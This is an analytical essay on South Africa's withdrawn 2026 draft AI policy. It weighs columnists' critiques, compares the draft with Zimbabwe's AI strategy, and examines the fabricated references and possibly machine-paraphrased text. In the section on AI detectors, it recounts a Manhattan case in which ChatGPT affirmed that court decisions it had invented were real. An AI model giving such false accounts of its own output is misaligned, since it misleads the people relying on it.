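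This is a good answer to most of what Burger-Smidt wrote. Whether a hospital may reuse its scans to train a model depends on details that a code of conduct for healthcare could handle better than a national policy. The DCDT should still have set a deadline for the code and named someone to write it, since the Information Regulator is short of money and has not yet issued guidelines on section 71.

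The answer is about half right on procurement. Contract terms belong in the Treasury's regulations, but the policy could have stated in one sentence the principle that no single company should supply AI to all of the state's critical functions. Similarly, a later law could settle the number of seats on the Ethics Board, but the policy should have decided whether the board would be independent. Instead, the DCDT left open the possibility of a board under government influence.

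The answer fails for the Monitoring Centre and the combined data. The DCDT had already decided that both would exist, so it could not reasonably postpone saying what they were for. It needed only to rule out tracking individuals, or to state when the government could track them and who would have to approve it. The clause on personal data is a principle, and later regulations would have had to follow it or ignore it. Malatsi's formal notice of 12 June withdrew the draft "in its entirety", ITWeb reported, so the DCDT can drop the clause from the next version without having to explain why.

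## The view that the draft contained no policy and that Zimbabwe's is better

Adams and Burger-Smidt each found important questions that the draft left open, but Phillip de Wet, a columnist for the technology news site ITWeb, thought it left practically everything open. On 4 May, days after two officials were suspended over the false references, de Wet (2026) wrote in *Hallucinations aren't the big insult in SA's draft AI policy* that these references were not even among the draft's ten worst problems.

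He does not list ten, but he makes several serious charges. He says the government had not made "a single decision of consequence", wanted to create new regulators while giving their work to existing ones, and had written some sentences that were nonsense. He also says Zimbabwe, whose economy is about an eighth the size of South Africa's, had produced something far better with help from Unesco, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The column is mocking and exaggerates for effect, but most of its claims are specific enough to check.

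### The four approaches in section 5

De Wet wrote that the draft presented every possible approach to policy and required the government to implement all of them equally. He was presumably thinking of section 5, a three-page chapter in which the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) set out four approaches to AI with the advantages and drawbacks of each:

- An ethics-first approach would impose strict safeguards from the start, such as an ethics checklist at every stage of development. The DCDT thought this could build trust in a country with a history of discrimination, but might raise costs and delay useful AI in policing and education.
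- Flexible regulation would let companies test products under supervision, and officials would revise the rules as they learned. This might attract start-ups. But regulators could miss dangers, standards could differ between sectors, and South Africa has no tradition of regulating this way.
- An economy-focused strategy would favour uses of AI that raise productivity in industries such as mining and agriculture. Its main danger is greater inequality.
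- Alignment with global standards would make South Africa's rules compatible with those of other countries and might bring in investment, but rules written abroad may not suit local needs.

At the end of the chapter, the DCDT called a combination of all four "an ideal approach". De Wet's summary is slightly unfair, because the DCDT sensibly wrote that the mixture should depend on "the innovation and safety needs of each sector", not that the four should count equally. A hospital might face strict ethical rules, for example, while a start-up making software for farmers might get a lenient trial period.

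However, the DCDT did not match any sector to an approach or explain which approach should take priority when two conflict. Suppose the police want to use facial recognition. An ethics-first regulator would make them show that the software is equally accurate for all groups before they use it. A flexible regulator would let them try it in one district and monitor the results. The police cannot do both, so the advice to combine the approaches does not help them decide.

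The DCDT seems to have partly noticed the problem. Just after recommending the combination, it mentioned three more approaches and wrote that before considering them "there must be clarity on the best policy and strategy approaches". The three were principles-based regulation, which relies on broad duties instead of detailed rules; a guardrails approach, which sets limits within which organisations can experiment; and "just AI", which aims to reduce inequality. About thirty pages later, all three appear again, each with the label "OPTION" followed by the words "the policy advocates", so readers cannot tell whether the DCDT had chosen all of them or none.

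### What the draft did decide

Section 5 gives a misleading impression of the rest of the document. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies was much firmer in section 7, on governance, and in parts of section 9. The draft would require organisations to explain high-risk AI, name someone accountable for it and tell people when an automated decision affects them. It would also make bias tests compulsory for high-stakes systems and human rights assessments compulsory for government ones, and hold foreign providers to local standards. Critical systems should have "built-in safety brakes", and the government would have to review the whole policy every three years, or sooner if technology or the law changes significantly.

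These are decisions, though general ones. The duty to explain high-risk AI partly settles the facial recognition example, because the police would have to be able to explain a match.

The DCDT also made some larger decisions almost in passing. It wanted to treat universal internet access as "a fundamental socio-economic right", a status the Constitution gives to housing and healthcare, and to apply the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes large online platforms assess the risks they create and submit to independent audits. It also wrote that local standards benchmarked against global ones should count as legal and enforceable "even as they change internationally". Read literally, this could let foreign standards bodies change South African rules without a vote in South Africa. The DCDT may not have thought these proposals through, but they would have had major consequences,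 and de Wet was wrong that the draft contained no such proposals.

His criticism is stronger on how the commitments would take effect. None of the duties comes with a penalty, and the duty to explain AI depends on the undefined word "sufficient". The DCDT also left open the questions that probably matter most to companies planning an investment. It presented a licence for high-risk AI and new legislation as options, and gave arguments for both foreign and domestic computing infrastructure without choosing between them.

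De Wet complained that at some points the policy was to make a policy "at some unspecified point in the future". This is nearly right, since the DCDT's conclusion left each sector to set measurable targets, assign them to institutions and find a budget. The DCDT did specify that sectors should adopt their strategies in 2026/27, but its timetable was already behind schedule when it was published.

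### The reply in the explanatory note

Before de Wet wrote, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies had already used its explanatory note to defend the draft's open-ended language as a deliberate choice that "creates the opportunity for engagement". It asked readers to treat the draft as an indication of the government's "current thinking", and said traditional ways of making policy were unlikely to cope with a technology that changes so quickly.

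On this view, de Wet was criticising a consultation draft for not settling questions that the consultation was meant to help settle. A detailed rule could also be out of date by the time officials finalise it. De Wet pointed out how much AI agents had changed since August 2024, when they were "just wrappers around chatbots". He meant this as a reason for the government to hurry, but it is also a reason not to write rules around the products of a particular year.

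The reply works well for definitions but less well for section 5. The DCDT had already consulted once, on the 2024 framework, and a list of possible approaches would have suited that stage. By 2026 it could have explained which approach the submissions favoured and whether it agreed, but the draft does not explain this.

People also find it easier to comment on a proposal than on a list of options. If the DCDT had proposed requiring hospitals to have a licence for diagnostic software, hospitals could have replied with estimates of the cost and the delay to patients, and the DCDT could have revised the proposal. Hospitals can estimate very little when they are told only that some combination of approaches would be ideal. The DCDT could have marked its preferred option in each case while keeping the draft just as open to change.

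### Ubuntu and intergenerational equity

De Wet wrote that the draft makes ubuntu the guide for everything in a "throwaway line" and never mentions it again. He said it does much the same with intergenerational equity, the idea that today's decisions should be fair to future generations.

The word "ubuntu" appears twice in the 86-page draft, on pages 66 and 67. On page 66, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies called it the base for projects that develop AI for rural areas, healthcare and local languages. On page 67, under the heading "Ubuntu as a beacon and a lens", the department made it the guide for AI policy as a whole. That entry is three sentences long, slightly more than a throwaway line, but de Wet is right that the word does not appear again.

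The DCDT placed the entry in the pillar on culture, after the chapters on regulation, governance and ethics. This is odd, because a principle that guides the whole policy would normally come before the proposals that depend on it.

It is hard to find anything in the draft that depends on ubuntu, even allowing that officials can apply a principle without naming it, which a word count would miss. The three sentences derive human dignity, fairness, transparency and accountability from ubuntu, but the DCDT had already taken nearly all of these from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, whose principles it quoted at length in section 4. Ubuntu could have supported more distinctive rules, but the DCDT did not explore them. For example, a company that wants to train a model on recordings of isiXhosa speakers normally needs consent from each speaker, if it needs consent at all. A philosophy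 based on community might also give the community a say, or a share of the profits.

The phrase "intergenerational equity" also appears twice, in the foreword on page 4 and on page 20, where the DCDT called it "a central pillar of the national AI policy". But it is not one of the six pillars the DCDT listed nineteen pages later. The omission is more embarrassing because the government had announced the draft as a way to spread AI's benefits and risks fairly across generations.

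The idea does appear in parts of the draft under other names. The DCDT wanted to limit the environmental damage from data centres, secure critical minerals for the long term and protect children from manipulative AI. But the draft gave no method for weighing the interests of future people against those of people alive now. A data centre might bring investment this year and use scarce water for decades, and the draft would not help an official decide whether to approve it.

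### Sentences that mean little

De Wet also complained of "nonsensical word salad" in the draft. His favourite example is a sentence in which shared supercomputing centres, "such as AI giga-factories", help start-ups and researchers and promote compliance with sector-specific regulations.

The first half makes sense. "Giga-factories", a term the European Union also uses, are very large AI computing centres, and researchers who cannot afford their own computers could share one. The second half is puzzling because access to a supercomputer does not make an organisation comply with regulations. The previous sentence, about building infrastructure in South Africa to protect data sovereignty, suggests a possible meaning. A bank or hospital may find it easier to follow rules on sending data abroad if it can rent computing power at home. If the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies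 meant this, it left out a step that readers need to understand the sentence. It put the basic proposal much more clearly on the next page.

There are worse examples that de Wet did not use. On page 75, the DCDT wrote that it planned to test AI policies on a small scale "to create risks" before extending them. On the next page, it wrote that the same tests were meant to "identify risks". In one passage, the National AI Safety Institute establishes the "art" of AI safety, while elsewhere it advances the science. Another passage refers to the "Artificial Institute of South Africa", apparently missing the word "Intelligence".

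In most of these cases, a patient reader can work out the meaning from a clearer version elsewhere in the draft, so de Wet's stronger claim, that the sentences mean nothing, is usually wrong. His complaint about the process is harder to answer, because the text passed through the department and Cabinet and nobody corrected a sentence in which the stated purpose of a pilot project is to create risks.

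### How Zimbabwe prepared its strategy

De Wet thought the worst insult was that Zimbabwe had done better. Its government began with a readiness assessment, a standard exercise in which a country examines its laws, skills, research and infrastructure before deciding what to do about AI. The assessment was part of a pilot of Unesco's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Chingwere reported in *Nation selected to pilot UNESCO AI recommendation* that Zimbabwe is one of six African countries in the pilot.

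Zimbabwe's Cabinet approved the assessment in June 2025, according to Made's *Govt unveils national AI strategy*. Its main conclusion was that the country needed a comprehensive national strategy to deal with challenges including foreign dominance, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Zimbabwe Partners with UNESCO on AI Strategy*. Unesco also identified strengths. Techsoma Africa reported that Zimbabwe ranked 17th in the world for science and engineering graduates in the 2023 Global Innovation Index.

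Unesco then supported the drafting of the strategy itself, according to Digital Watch's *Zimbabwe advances AI national strategy with UNESCO support*. Officials held public consultations in Harare on 28 August 2025, in Bulawayo on 9 September and in Masvingo on 11 September. Cabinet approved the strategy in October, and President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched it in Harare on 13 March 2026, four weeks before South Africa published its draft. UN Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation* reported that the UN's senior representative in the country stood beside him.

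De Wet's praise for the preparation seems deserved. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies also wanted to measure South Africa's readiness for AI, but after the policy took effect, as a way of monitoring it. Its analysis in section 3 used a "Futures Triangle", which sorts the forces acting on a country into the push of the present, the pull of the future and the weight of the past. The department listed the digital divide, inequality and resistance to change among these forces, but gave no figures for any of them. It also drew on a presidential commission's report from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

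Zimbabwe's consultation was less impressive than its assessment. Cabinet approved the strategy at most seven weeks after the meeting in Masvingo, which left little time for major changes. Tashinga Magaya, in *Strategy without statute*, called the process relatively open but found it unclear whether the meetings represented people outside the cities or those most likely to be affected by automated decisions. South Africa planned to accept written comments from anyone for two months.

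### What Zimbabwe decided

Zimbabwe's strategy covers 2026 to 2030 and is 73 pages long. Its six pillars (skills, infrastructure, adoption, governance, research and international cooperation) are not very different from South Africa's. The OECD's *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026) is a useful official summary, although Zimbabwe's government supplied the entry.

The difference is that Zimbabwe attached named projects and numbers to them. Project Pangolin is a national platform that would give local researchers and developers computing power and datasets. The Innovation Crucible is a regulatory sandbox whose first group should consist of five to seven financial technology and telecommunications companies, iAfrica reported. The Mugove fund would invest government money in AI start-ups alongside private investors. An annual competition would reward AI solutions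 to national problems, beginning with food security. A public campaign called Nzwisiso.ai would teach people about AI.

De Wet wrote that Zimbabwe had set performance indicators and deadlines for things that are "achievable". Techsoma Africa lists targets including 1,000 "Master AI Teachers", two national centres of excellence by 2028 and over 50,000 certifications for professionals by the last phase. According to iAfrica, the Nzwisiso.ai campaign aims to reach 60 per cent of adults by 2030. This target may be achievable mainly because it is loose, since a radio advertisement can reach millions of people without teaching them much.

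Other targets look too ambitious. Magaya wrote that primary schools were supposed to teach AI literacy by the end of 2026, about seven months later, in a country that has lacked teachers for over a decade. The government also wanted to spread AI through twelve sectors, from mining to tourism, in five years, without saying which would come first. Several better-funded African states have needed more than five years to digitise one sector.

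A specific target is useful even when a government misses it, because people can measure the shortfall. If Zimbabwe has trained 300 master teachers by 2030, it will have missed its goal by 700. The DCDT's promise of a "robust AI talent pool" is too vague for anyone to prove that the department failed to keep it.

| | South Africa's draft policy | Zimbabwe's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft for public comment from 10 April 2026 until its withdrawal on 26 April | Final strategy, with Cabinet approval in October 2025 and a launch on 13 March 2026 |
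| Decisions made | Regulation by level of risk, with duties to explain high-risk AI and keep humans in control. No decision on licences, legislation or foreign computing | Five named projects, twelve target sectors and ubuntu as the basis for ethics. No risk categories in law |
| Targets | No numbers, as sectors would set their own | Includes two centres of excellence by 2028, 1,000 master teachers and over 50,000 certifications |
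| Institutions | Seven new bodies alongside existing regulators | A council, an implementation office, working groups and a regulatory committee inside the telecommunications regulator |
| Funding | No budget for the new bodies | No implementation budget, and an investment fund of unstated size |
| Enforcement | No powers of its own, though POPIA and other laws apply | No powers of its own, though a data protection law of 2021 applies |

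### New regulators in both countries

De Wet found it absurd that South Africa would set up six regulatory bodies (he counted the Monitoring Centre separately) and still ask ICASA and others to regulate AI. Using old and new regulators together is not a contradiction in itself, though the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) left the boundaries between them unclear. De Wet was right that the DCDT had raised the possibility of accrediting AI "end-users", which would include anyone who uses a chatbot.

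He did not mention that Zimbabwe also plans several new bodies. A National AI Council would set direction, and an AI Strategy Implementation Office would carry out the plan with help from technical working groups. ITWeb Africa's *Zimbabwe unveils five-year strategy for AI innovation* reports that the office would be in the information technology ministry and that the proposed regulator, the National Digital Regulatory Committee, would be under the telecommunications regulator, POTRAZ.

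This structure is simpler than South Africa's and makes it clearer who is in charge, but it gives one organisation a great deal of power. POTRAZ already regulates telecommunications and enforces data protection, and it would also run the sandbox. If a mobile money company in the sandbox misused its customers' data, POTRAZ would have to investigate a company it had selected, for conduct during a trial it was supervising. Magaya warned of a "super-regulator", a fear that the media freedom group MISA Zimbabwe had raised in 2021. Magaya suggested either a dedicated AI body or separate units within POTRAZ with their own budgets.

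### Comparing a strategy with a policy

Zimbabwe's document, which De Wet called a policy, is a strategy. By Rachel Adams's definition, a strategy sets priorities and leaves the rules to a policy. Zimbabwe's document should therefore contain targets and deadlines, and it had less need to decide which AI systems require a licence. Criticising the DCDT for having fewer targets is somewhat misplaced, because its draft is a policy, which is meant to set rules.

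The comparison is partly fair, though, because the DCDT put a lot of strategy into its policy. It proposed research centres, supercomputers, start-up accelerators and community hubs, and could easily have stated how many it wanted and by when. Zimbabwe did better on these matters.

South Africa had decided more about regulation than Zimbabwe had. Magaya wrote that Zimbabwe's strategy discusses risk-based regulation, but that no legislation yet puts the risk levels into practice. South Africa had no such legislation either, but the DCDT had named several high-risk uses and attached duties to them.

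The two documents were also at different stages, since Zimbabwe's Cabinet had approved a final text and South Africa's had approved one for comment. It would be fairer to compare South Africa's draft with whatever version Zimbabwean officials took to Harare in August 2025. The difference in stage excuses some of the gaps in the DCDT's draft, but South Africa had started earlier, publishing its first discussion document in April 2024, more than a year before Zimbabwe's Cabinet approved the readiness assessment.

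### Criticism of Zimbabwe's strategy

Some Zimbabwean writers were less enthusiastic than de Wet. Magaya, a law graduate who founded an AI governance and compliance firm in Harare, praised the strategy's structure and specific projects, but thought the government had done only "the easier half" of the job. African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute*, a shorter version of Magaya's article, explains that nobody can sue, fine a company or enforce anything under the strategy. The new regulator will have no legal authority until Parliament passes an act to create it. Magaya wanted that act introduced within twelve to eighteen months. The legal point is correct, although a compliance firm would benefit from such an act.

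Much of this criticism would be familiar to South Africans. Zimbabwe's strategy has no implementation budget, even though the government wants data centres of the highest reliability grade. Magaya wrote that these typically cost tens of millions of US dollars before staff and electricity. The Habari Network's *Zimbabwe's AI gambit* (2026) called the strategy the most detailed in Southern Africa but doubted that the country had the money, staff and internet connections to carry it out.

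De Wet contrasted South Africa's reliance on a "stone-age LLM" with Zimbabwe's reliance on Unesco. But Zimbabwe's policy has no published reference list, so readers cannot check its sources the way News24 checked South Africa's. African Law Matters recommended that the government publish a verified list, which would cost almost nothing.

De Wet's claim that Zimbabwe gave ubuntu "practical expression" is doubtful too. iAfrica reported that the strategy's governance pillar rests on ubuntu and aims to require AI systems to promote social cohesion and collective well-being. This makes ubuntu much more prominent than it was in South Africa's draft. But in African Law Matters, Magaya asked what ubuntu offers someone denied a loan because of a credit-scoring model, and found that the strategy did not yet turn it into procedural rights. Magaya suggested a legal right to an explanation, based on ubuntu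 instead of European law. The DCDT had proposed much the same right without connecting it to ubuntu.

South Africans can use existing laws in such cases. Magaya points to section 71 of POPIA and to the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, which entitles people to fair procedures and reasons when the state makes a decision that affects their rights. Zimbabwe's main equivalent is its Cyber and Data Protection Act, which has been in force since March 2022 but has led to few publicly visible enforcement actions.

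De Wet also overlooked the risk that Zimbabwe's government could misuse the strategy. The Standard's *Implications of Zim's National AI Strategy on freedom of expression* objected to a planned platform for verifying information, to open-ended references to the national interest, and to a monitoring centre without judicial oversight. De Wet had ridiculed South Africa's Monitoring Centre for its undefined purpose. Wanyama, in *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy*, an analysis for the African digital rights group CIPESA, also found the strategy's safeguards weak, and the Zimbabwean news outlet CITE noted that it has no data plan for 14 of the country's indigenous languages.

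### Zimbabwe's progress by mid-2026

The strategy's first phase, Foundation Building, covers 2025 and 2026, so like South Africa's timetable, it began before the document appeared. iAfrica instead describes an opening sprint over the first 100 days of 2026. If that is right, 72 of those days had passed by the end of launch day.

It is difficult to tell what the government has achieved since then. According to the OECD entry, there will be performance indicators, annual reviews and public dashboards, but Magaya looked for a dashboard more than halfway through the first phase and found none. There was also no visible sign of the "Come Home to Build" programme, which is meant to bring back skilled Zimbabweans from abroad. Magaya had returned after studying in The Hague and knew of others who had done the same.

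The Herald's *Government to introduce AI in schools by 2027* reported that Zimbabwe's government had set up a committee of several ministries to steer the work. Bulawayo24's *ZOU certifies 78 AI educators* reported that the Zimbabwe Open University certified 78 educators in the use of AI around June 2026. It is unclear whether they count as Master AI Teachers. If they do, Zimbabwe has 922 left to train.

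## Whether the fabricated references discredit the rest of the draft

De Wet thought the draft had at least ten faults worse than its fake references, but The Next Web argued that the six known fakes cast doubt on all 67 references and on the analysis behind the policy.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that AI supplied some references and nothing else, that AI wrote much of the text, and that the policy's reasoning depends on research that does not exist. The last would be the most damaging. It is also the easiest to check, because anyone can look up where the draft cites its sources.

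### How journalists found and counted the fakes

News24 looked for the listed articles in the cited journals and published five examples that it could not find. In one case, the journal seems not to exist. In the other four, the journal is real but did not publish the article.

A reader can repeat the check in a few minutes. Entry 9 in the list is "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa" by A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh, supposedly on pages 207 to 217 of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, volume 41, issue 2. The contents page of that issue shows what begins on page 207, and a Google Scholar search for the exact title should find the article if it appeared anywhere else. Even without these checks, the entry looks odd because a study of legal frameworks would fit better in a law journal. Dominic Griffiths, the journal's managing editor, told News24 that it had published no such article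 and that nobody called Burman had ever written for it.

Entry 5 is quicker to check because it cites an "AI Policy Journal" that News24 found no trace of. Genuine entries are often even easier to check. For example, the entry for a well-known 2015 paper on deep learning includes a DOI, a permanent link to the article in *Nature*.

The editors of *AI & Society* and the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* also told News24 that they had no record of the articles credited to their journals. Johan Fourie, a Stellenbosch economist, checked three of the references and concluded that they were made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who built software to find hallucinated citations, flagged at least four in the draft, according to Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy*.

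The exact number of fictitious references is still uncertain. News24 wrote that there were at least six but did not identify the sixth. iAfrica reported that Malatsi told a parliamentary committee the number was "at least up to a maximum of six", which turns News24's minimum into a maximum. He also said his department had discovered the problem only after the media reported it.

At least five of the list's seven journal articles about AI in South Africa or Africa are fake. The overall count of six fakes in 67 entries understates the problem, because 28 of the entries are not research but submissions to the government on the 2024 framework from companies, public bodies and individuals. Many of the others are general works on AI from abroad.

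The other two are a 2021 article by Etale and Naidoo on accountability in African AI policies, and one from the same year by I. Fourie (not the economist) and A. Botha on AI ethics in South Africa. News24 did not name either, though one may be the sixth fake it reported. Like the five named fakes, both have precise page numbers and no link, which does not prove that they are false but makes them the obvious ones to check next.

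Eleven entries in the reference list, including all five fakes, put the title in quotation marks, while the rest do not. All eleven are about AI in South Africa or Africa, and none has a link. They look like a batch copied in from elsewhere. One entry combines a Human Rights Watch report and an article from the news site IT-Online under a single number, which a careful reader would have noticed. Nothing in the batch is dated later than 2024, so the fakes may have been in the document for more than a year before Cabinet approved it.

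Anné Verhoef, a philosopher who directs the AI hub at North-West University, told News24 that a language model asked for sources predicts what credible ones would look like. For South African research on AI regulation, it might cite an article that doesn't exist, with two surnames common among local academics, a title with a colon in the middle, a respectable journal and a plausible page range.

### Whether the policy relied on them

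The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) put 24 footnotes in the draft. Twenty-two of them support the definitions of artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning on pages 8 to 11. One is for the Futures Triangle on page 15, and the last is for a quotation from the OECD on page 21. The remaining pages have no footnotes, although they contain the four approaches to regulation, the seven new bodies and all six pillars.

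None of the 24 footnotes cites any of the five articles that News24 named. They appear only in the reference list at the back, and deleting them would not change a sentence of the policy. For example, the DCDT had no academic source, real or invented, for the AI Insurance Superfund. It had only the comparison with the Road Accident Fund.

In Daily Maverick's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations*, however, Schutters wrote that the fakes affected three of the six pillars and over a third of the policy. Schutters's main example was a 2024 article by "Müller Schmidt" in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, which the draft supposedly cited to justify its categories of high-risk AI. The gazetted draft does not contain this reference. The three pillars have no citations, and one of those Schutters named, "Economic Transformation", is not among the six. It is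 unclear where the example came from, but it is not evidence about the text the public was asked to comment on.

The lack of footnotes does not completely rule out that the fake articles influenced the draft. An official could have asked a chatbot for South African research, read its summary of an article that does not exist, and turned the summary into a sentence without citing anything. However, the fakes' titles are about broad subjects, such as accountability, digital rights and social justice, so the fakes could have inspired only the draft's most general statements. The DCDT could have taken most of those from the OECD and Unesco documents it was already using.

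One footnote, for the Futures Triangle, does need checking. The DCDT cited a 2008 article by the futurist Sohail Inayatullah, but the reference list instead has his 2023 article on the same subject. The 2008 article is the only footnoted work missing from the list. The mismatch may be ordinary carelessness, and the triangle is simple enough that readers can judge it without the article.

The other footnotes often fit the text poorly. The DCDT cited a paper on forecasting electricity consumption for its definition of machine learning, and a paper on the Nepalese stock market for a sentence about uses in healthcare, finance and digital markets. This does little harm, because the definitions are standard textbook ones.

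The draft usually has no evidence where it needs it. It gives no source for the forecast that AI will add US$19.9 trillion to the world economy, or for the warning that strict ethical rules could slow innovation, which the DCDT introduced with the words "it is often argued". The policy's reasoning rests on very little evidence of any kind, which is the main reason it is wrong to say that it rests on false evidence.

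The fakes do undermine the DCDT's statement in section 1.4 that its process was "phased, consultative, and evidence-based" and included desktop research. Without the five fakes, the local material in the list consists mostly of the submissions, the presidential commission's 2020 report, recommendations from a government advisory council, a working paper on digital platforms, and commentary from law firms and news sites. Some of this may be useful, but it is a much thinner evidence base than the list seemed to show.

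Fourie told News24 that doubts would now extend to the credibility of the whole document, which he called "regrettable but understandable". He is right about how readers will react. If nobody checked that a journal existed, probably nobody checked the forecast either. But this is a reason to doubt the draft's few factual claims. Most of the text consists of proposals, and a reader can decide whether South Africa needs an AI ombudsperson without trusting whoever compiled the references.

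### Whether AI wrote the text

Malatsi's explanation covered only the reference list. When News24 asked the DCDT whether it had also used AI for the body of the policy, the department said the document had gone through many versions since 2024 but did not answer the question.

Brainstorm did not believe that the drafters had used AI only for citations, arguing that most people who use generative AI let it write the bulk of the content. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is based on typical users. The drafters spent two years combining 32 submissions with comments from other departments, so they were not very typical and had plenty of human-written text to start from.

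Dirk Brand, who otherwise thought well of the draft, had a more specific theory. He told Currency that somebody had "tried to finish the document and then put it through an LLM" without checking the output. When Tim Cohen asked whether the authors might have written the policy first and then asked AI for academic support, Brand said that "could well be". The two guesses differ slightly, because the model reworks the text in the first and only adds references in the second. Brand had no inside knowledge of the drafting.

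The draft itself gives some support to his first guess. In section 9, the DCDT divided the six pillars into 14 "building blocks". Each one begins with an overview in ordinary paragraphs, followed by a bulleted list of detailed proposals. The two often cover the same points, but in several overviews the wording is strangely distorted:

| Subject | Wording in the overview | Wording in the detailed proposals |
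|---|---|---|
| AI in hospitals | "diagnosis by prediction" | "predictive diagnostics" |
| AI in schools | "individual learning platforms" | "personalised learning tools" |
| Control of critical systems | "under-human-command state" | "under human control" |
| The Safety Institute | "establish the art of AI safety" | "advancing the science of AI safety" |
| Purpose of pilot projects | "to create risks" | "to identify risks" |
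| Public bodies that supply data | "will be paid to finance innovations" | "Compensate the public institutions appropriately for their contributions" |

The overview replaces standard terms with awkward near-synonyms in the first three rows and with terms that change the meaning in the last three. For example, a public hospital that expected compensation for its data would read in the overview that it should finance start-ups.

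People who know a subject rarely write "diagnosis by prediction". Paraphrasing software often produces such phrases, because it swaps words for synonyms even when nobody uses the resulting phrase. This could also explain the sentence about giga-factories that de Wet mocked. In the detailed proposals, the DCDT wanted shared supercomputers for start-ups and researchers. Two pages later, it made a separate proposal for sector strategies with "seamless regulatory alignment". The overview seems to have merged these into one sentence, in which the supercomputers promote compliance.

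The detailed proposals look much more like the work of people. They contain a view that contradicts the previous paragraph, a long aside in brackets about the difference between deliberate and accidental bias, and small slips such as a missing verb and a repeated word. A language model seldom makes such slips, but one would expect them when several officials paste comments into a shared document.

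Most likely, then, people compiled the detailed proposals and someone used software to turn them into some of the overviews. The evidence for this is circumstantial. A tired official trying not to repeat phrases could have produced a few of the distortions, and some overviews also contain smooth paragraphs in a different style, which suggests that more than one writer or tool was involved. The evidence also does not show that the same person or program produced the references.

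AI detectors would not settle the matter. They estimate how closely a text resembles typical machine output, partly from how predictable the wording is. Policy documents are full of predictable wording, so a detector could easily flag a paragraph that an official wrote without AI. It could also miss machine text that somebody had edited or paraphrased.

Asking a chatbot whether it wrote the draft would be even less reliable, since it normally has no record of what it produced for other users and would have to guess from the style. Chatbots can also be wrong about their own output. TechCentral recalls a 2023 Manhattan case in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the six court decisions it had supplied were real, and it said they were, although it had invented them all. Fourie got a better result when he asked an AI tool about three of the draft's references, because it could not find them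 in academic databases. But he had already looked for them himself, and it is much easier to check whether a published article exists than to tell who wrote a paragraph.

Using a model to assess the draft's quality would not help either. It might flag that the pilot projects are supposed to create risks, but people also write bad policies, so this flaw would not show that AI wrote the draft.

The department's own files would be far better evidence. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reported that Malatsi said in September his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. If so, there are earlier drafts with comments on them. Comparing these would show when the distorted overviews appeared and whether the eleven similar references arrived at the same time. Also in September, Whitehead (2026), in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*,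 reported that Malatsi had admitted the references escaped this scrutiny. The overviews seem to have escaped it too, unless someone added them late.

Whether a machine wrote the sentences matters less than Brainstorm suggests, because Cabinet approved the proposals and the government would have been responsible for them whoever drafted them. The more practical problem is that the government had asked the public to comment on sentences that perhaps no official had meant. A group could have spent days objecting to a plan to make hospitals finance innovation when the government had no such plan.

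### Mashinini on information integrity

In The African Mirror's *South Africa's AI policy cited fake research, created by AI*, Nomalanga Mashinini, who teaches cyber law at the University of the Witwatersrand, argued that treating the affair as an embarrassment missed the point, because the draft lacked both epistemic integrity and information integrity. Epistemic integrity means that readers can check how research was done and trust the method. Information integrity means that the public can reasonably expect to rely on what an authoritative source publishes.

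On this view, the fakes do harm even if no proposal depends on them. People do not normally check whether the journals cited in a Government Gazette exist, and they should not have to. Mashinini adds that the fakes "manufactured seemingly credible African scholarly authority" and used the names of real journals to do it. The list supports this, since the fakes are concentrated in the part that was supposed to show local expertise. Anyone who used the list to learn what South African scholars think about AI would have found mostly made-up research.

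Mashinini argued that the department should follow three principles from its own draft. To be accountable, it should explain how far the fabricated references had affected the policy. To be transparent, it should disclose which tool it had used, who had used it and at what stage. To meet the principle of explainability, it should review each section so that the public could see which parts the fabricated references had shaped.

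The footnotes show that the department did not openly use the five known fakes to support any section. Only the department can answer the remaining questions. A review of each section would also have to cover more than the fakes. Mashinini wrote that the public submissions, unlike the invented articles, have a verifiable record. The list names the organisations that made them, but the draft never links a proposal to a particular submission. A reader cannot tell, for example, whether the idea of partnering with international cloud providers came from Microsoft, Huawei or an official.

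Mashinini's recommendation for the next version is less convincing. Mashinini argued that it should treat synthetic media and information integrity as a main pillar and give one existing body responsibility for them, with agreed definitions and remedies. In section 9.3.1.1 of the withdrawn draft, the DCDT already proposed strengthening the Information Regulator's work against misinformation and providing legal recourse against deepfakes, though it defined neither the offences nor the remedies. Filling these gaps would help people whose faces or voices appear in fake videos, but it would not have stopped an official from pasting false references into a policy. Preventing that requires a checking rule inside the government, not a new area of regulation.

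### Deloitte and the courts

Other institutions had made the same mistake. TechCentral reported that the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government last year because its report for the employment department contained fabricated academic references and a quotation from a court judgment that did not exist. The report had passed Deloitte's own quality checks. Deloitte admitted that it had used generative AI in the drafting and published a corrected version.

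The judge in the Manhattan case sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that relied on the six invented decisions. Fabricated case law later appeared in two South African cases, and in 2025 the country's Legal Practice Council began developing a framework for lawyers' use of AI. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI-generated text or citations slipping into official or quasi-official documents. Mashinini notes that academics have also listed fake sources.

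The damage a fake reference does depends on what the author used it for. A legal brief relies on earlier decisions, so its argument fails if those decisions don't exist. Deloitte's invented quotation was also worse than a stray entry in a bibliography, because it misrepresented what a court had said. By comparison, the South African draft relied very little on its known fakes.

The DCDT's checking was no better than in the other cases, though, and the department had more warning, because invented citations were a familiar problem by April 2026, including in South Africa. It was also the department responsible for the country's AI policy. It disclosed less than Deloitte, which confirmed that it had used AI in drafting. Malatsi said only that AI-generated citations were the "most plausible explanation".

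### Ndlovu's three remedies

Nkosinathi Ndlovu, who described the Deloitte and Manhattan cases for TechCentral, pointed out that the DCDT had proposed seven institutions to govern AI but apparently had no controls on its own use of it. He doubted that firing someone would fix this, and suggested three rules for the whole government.

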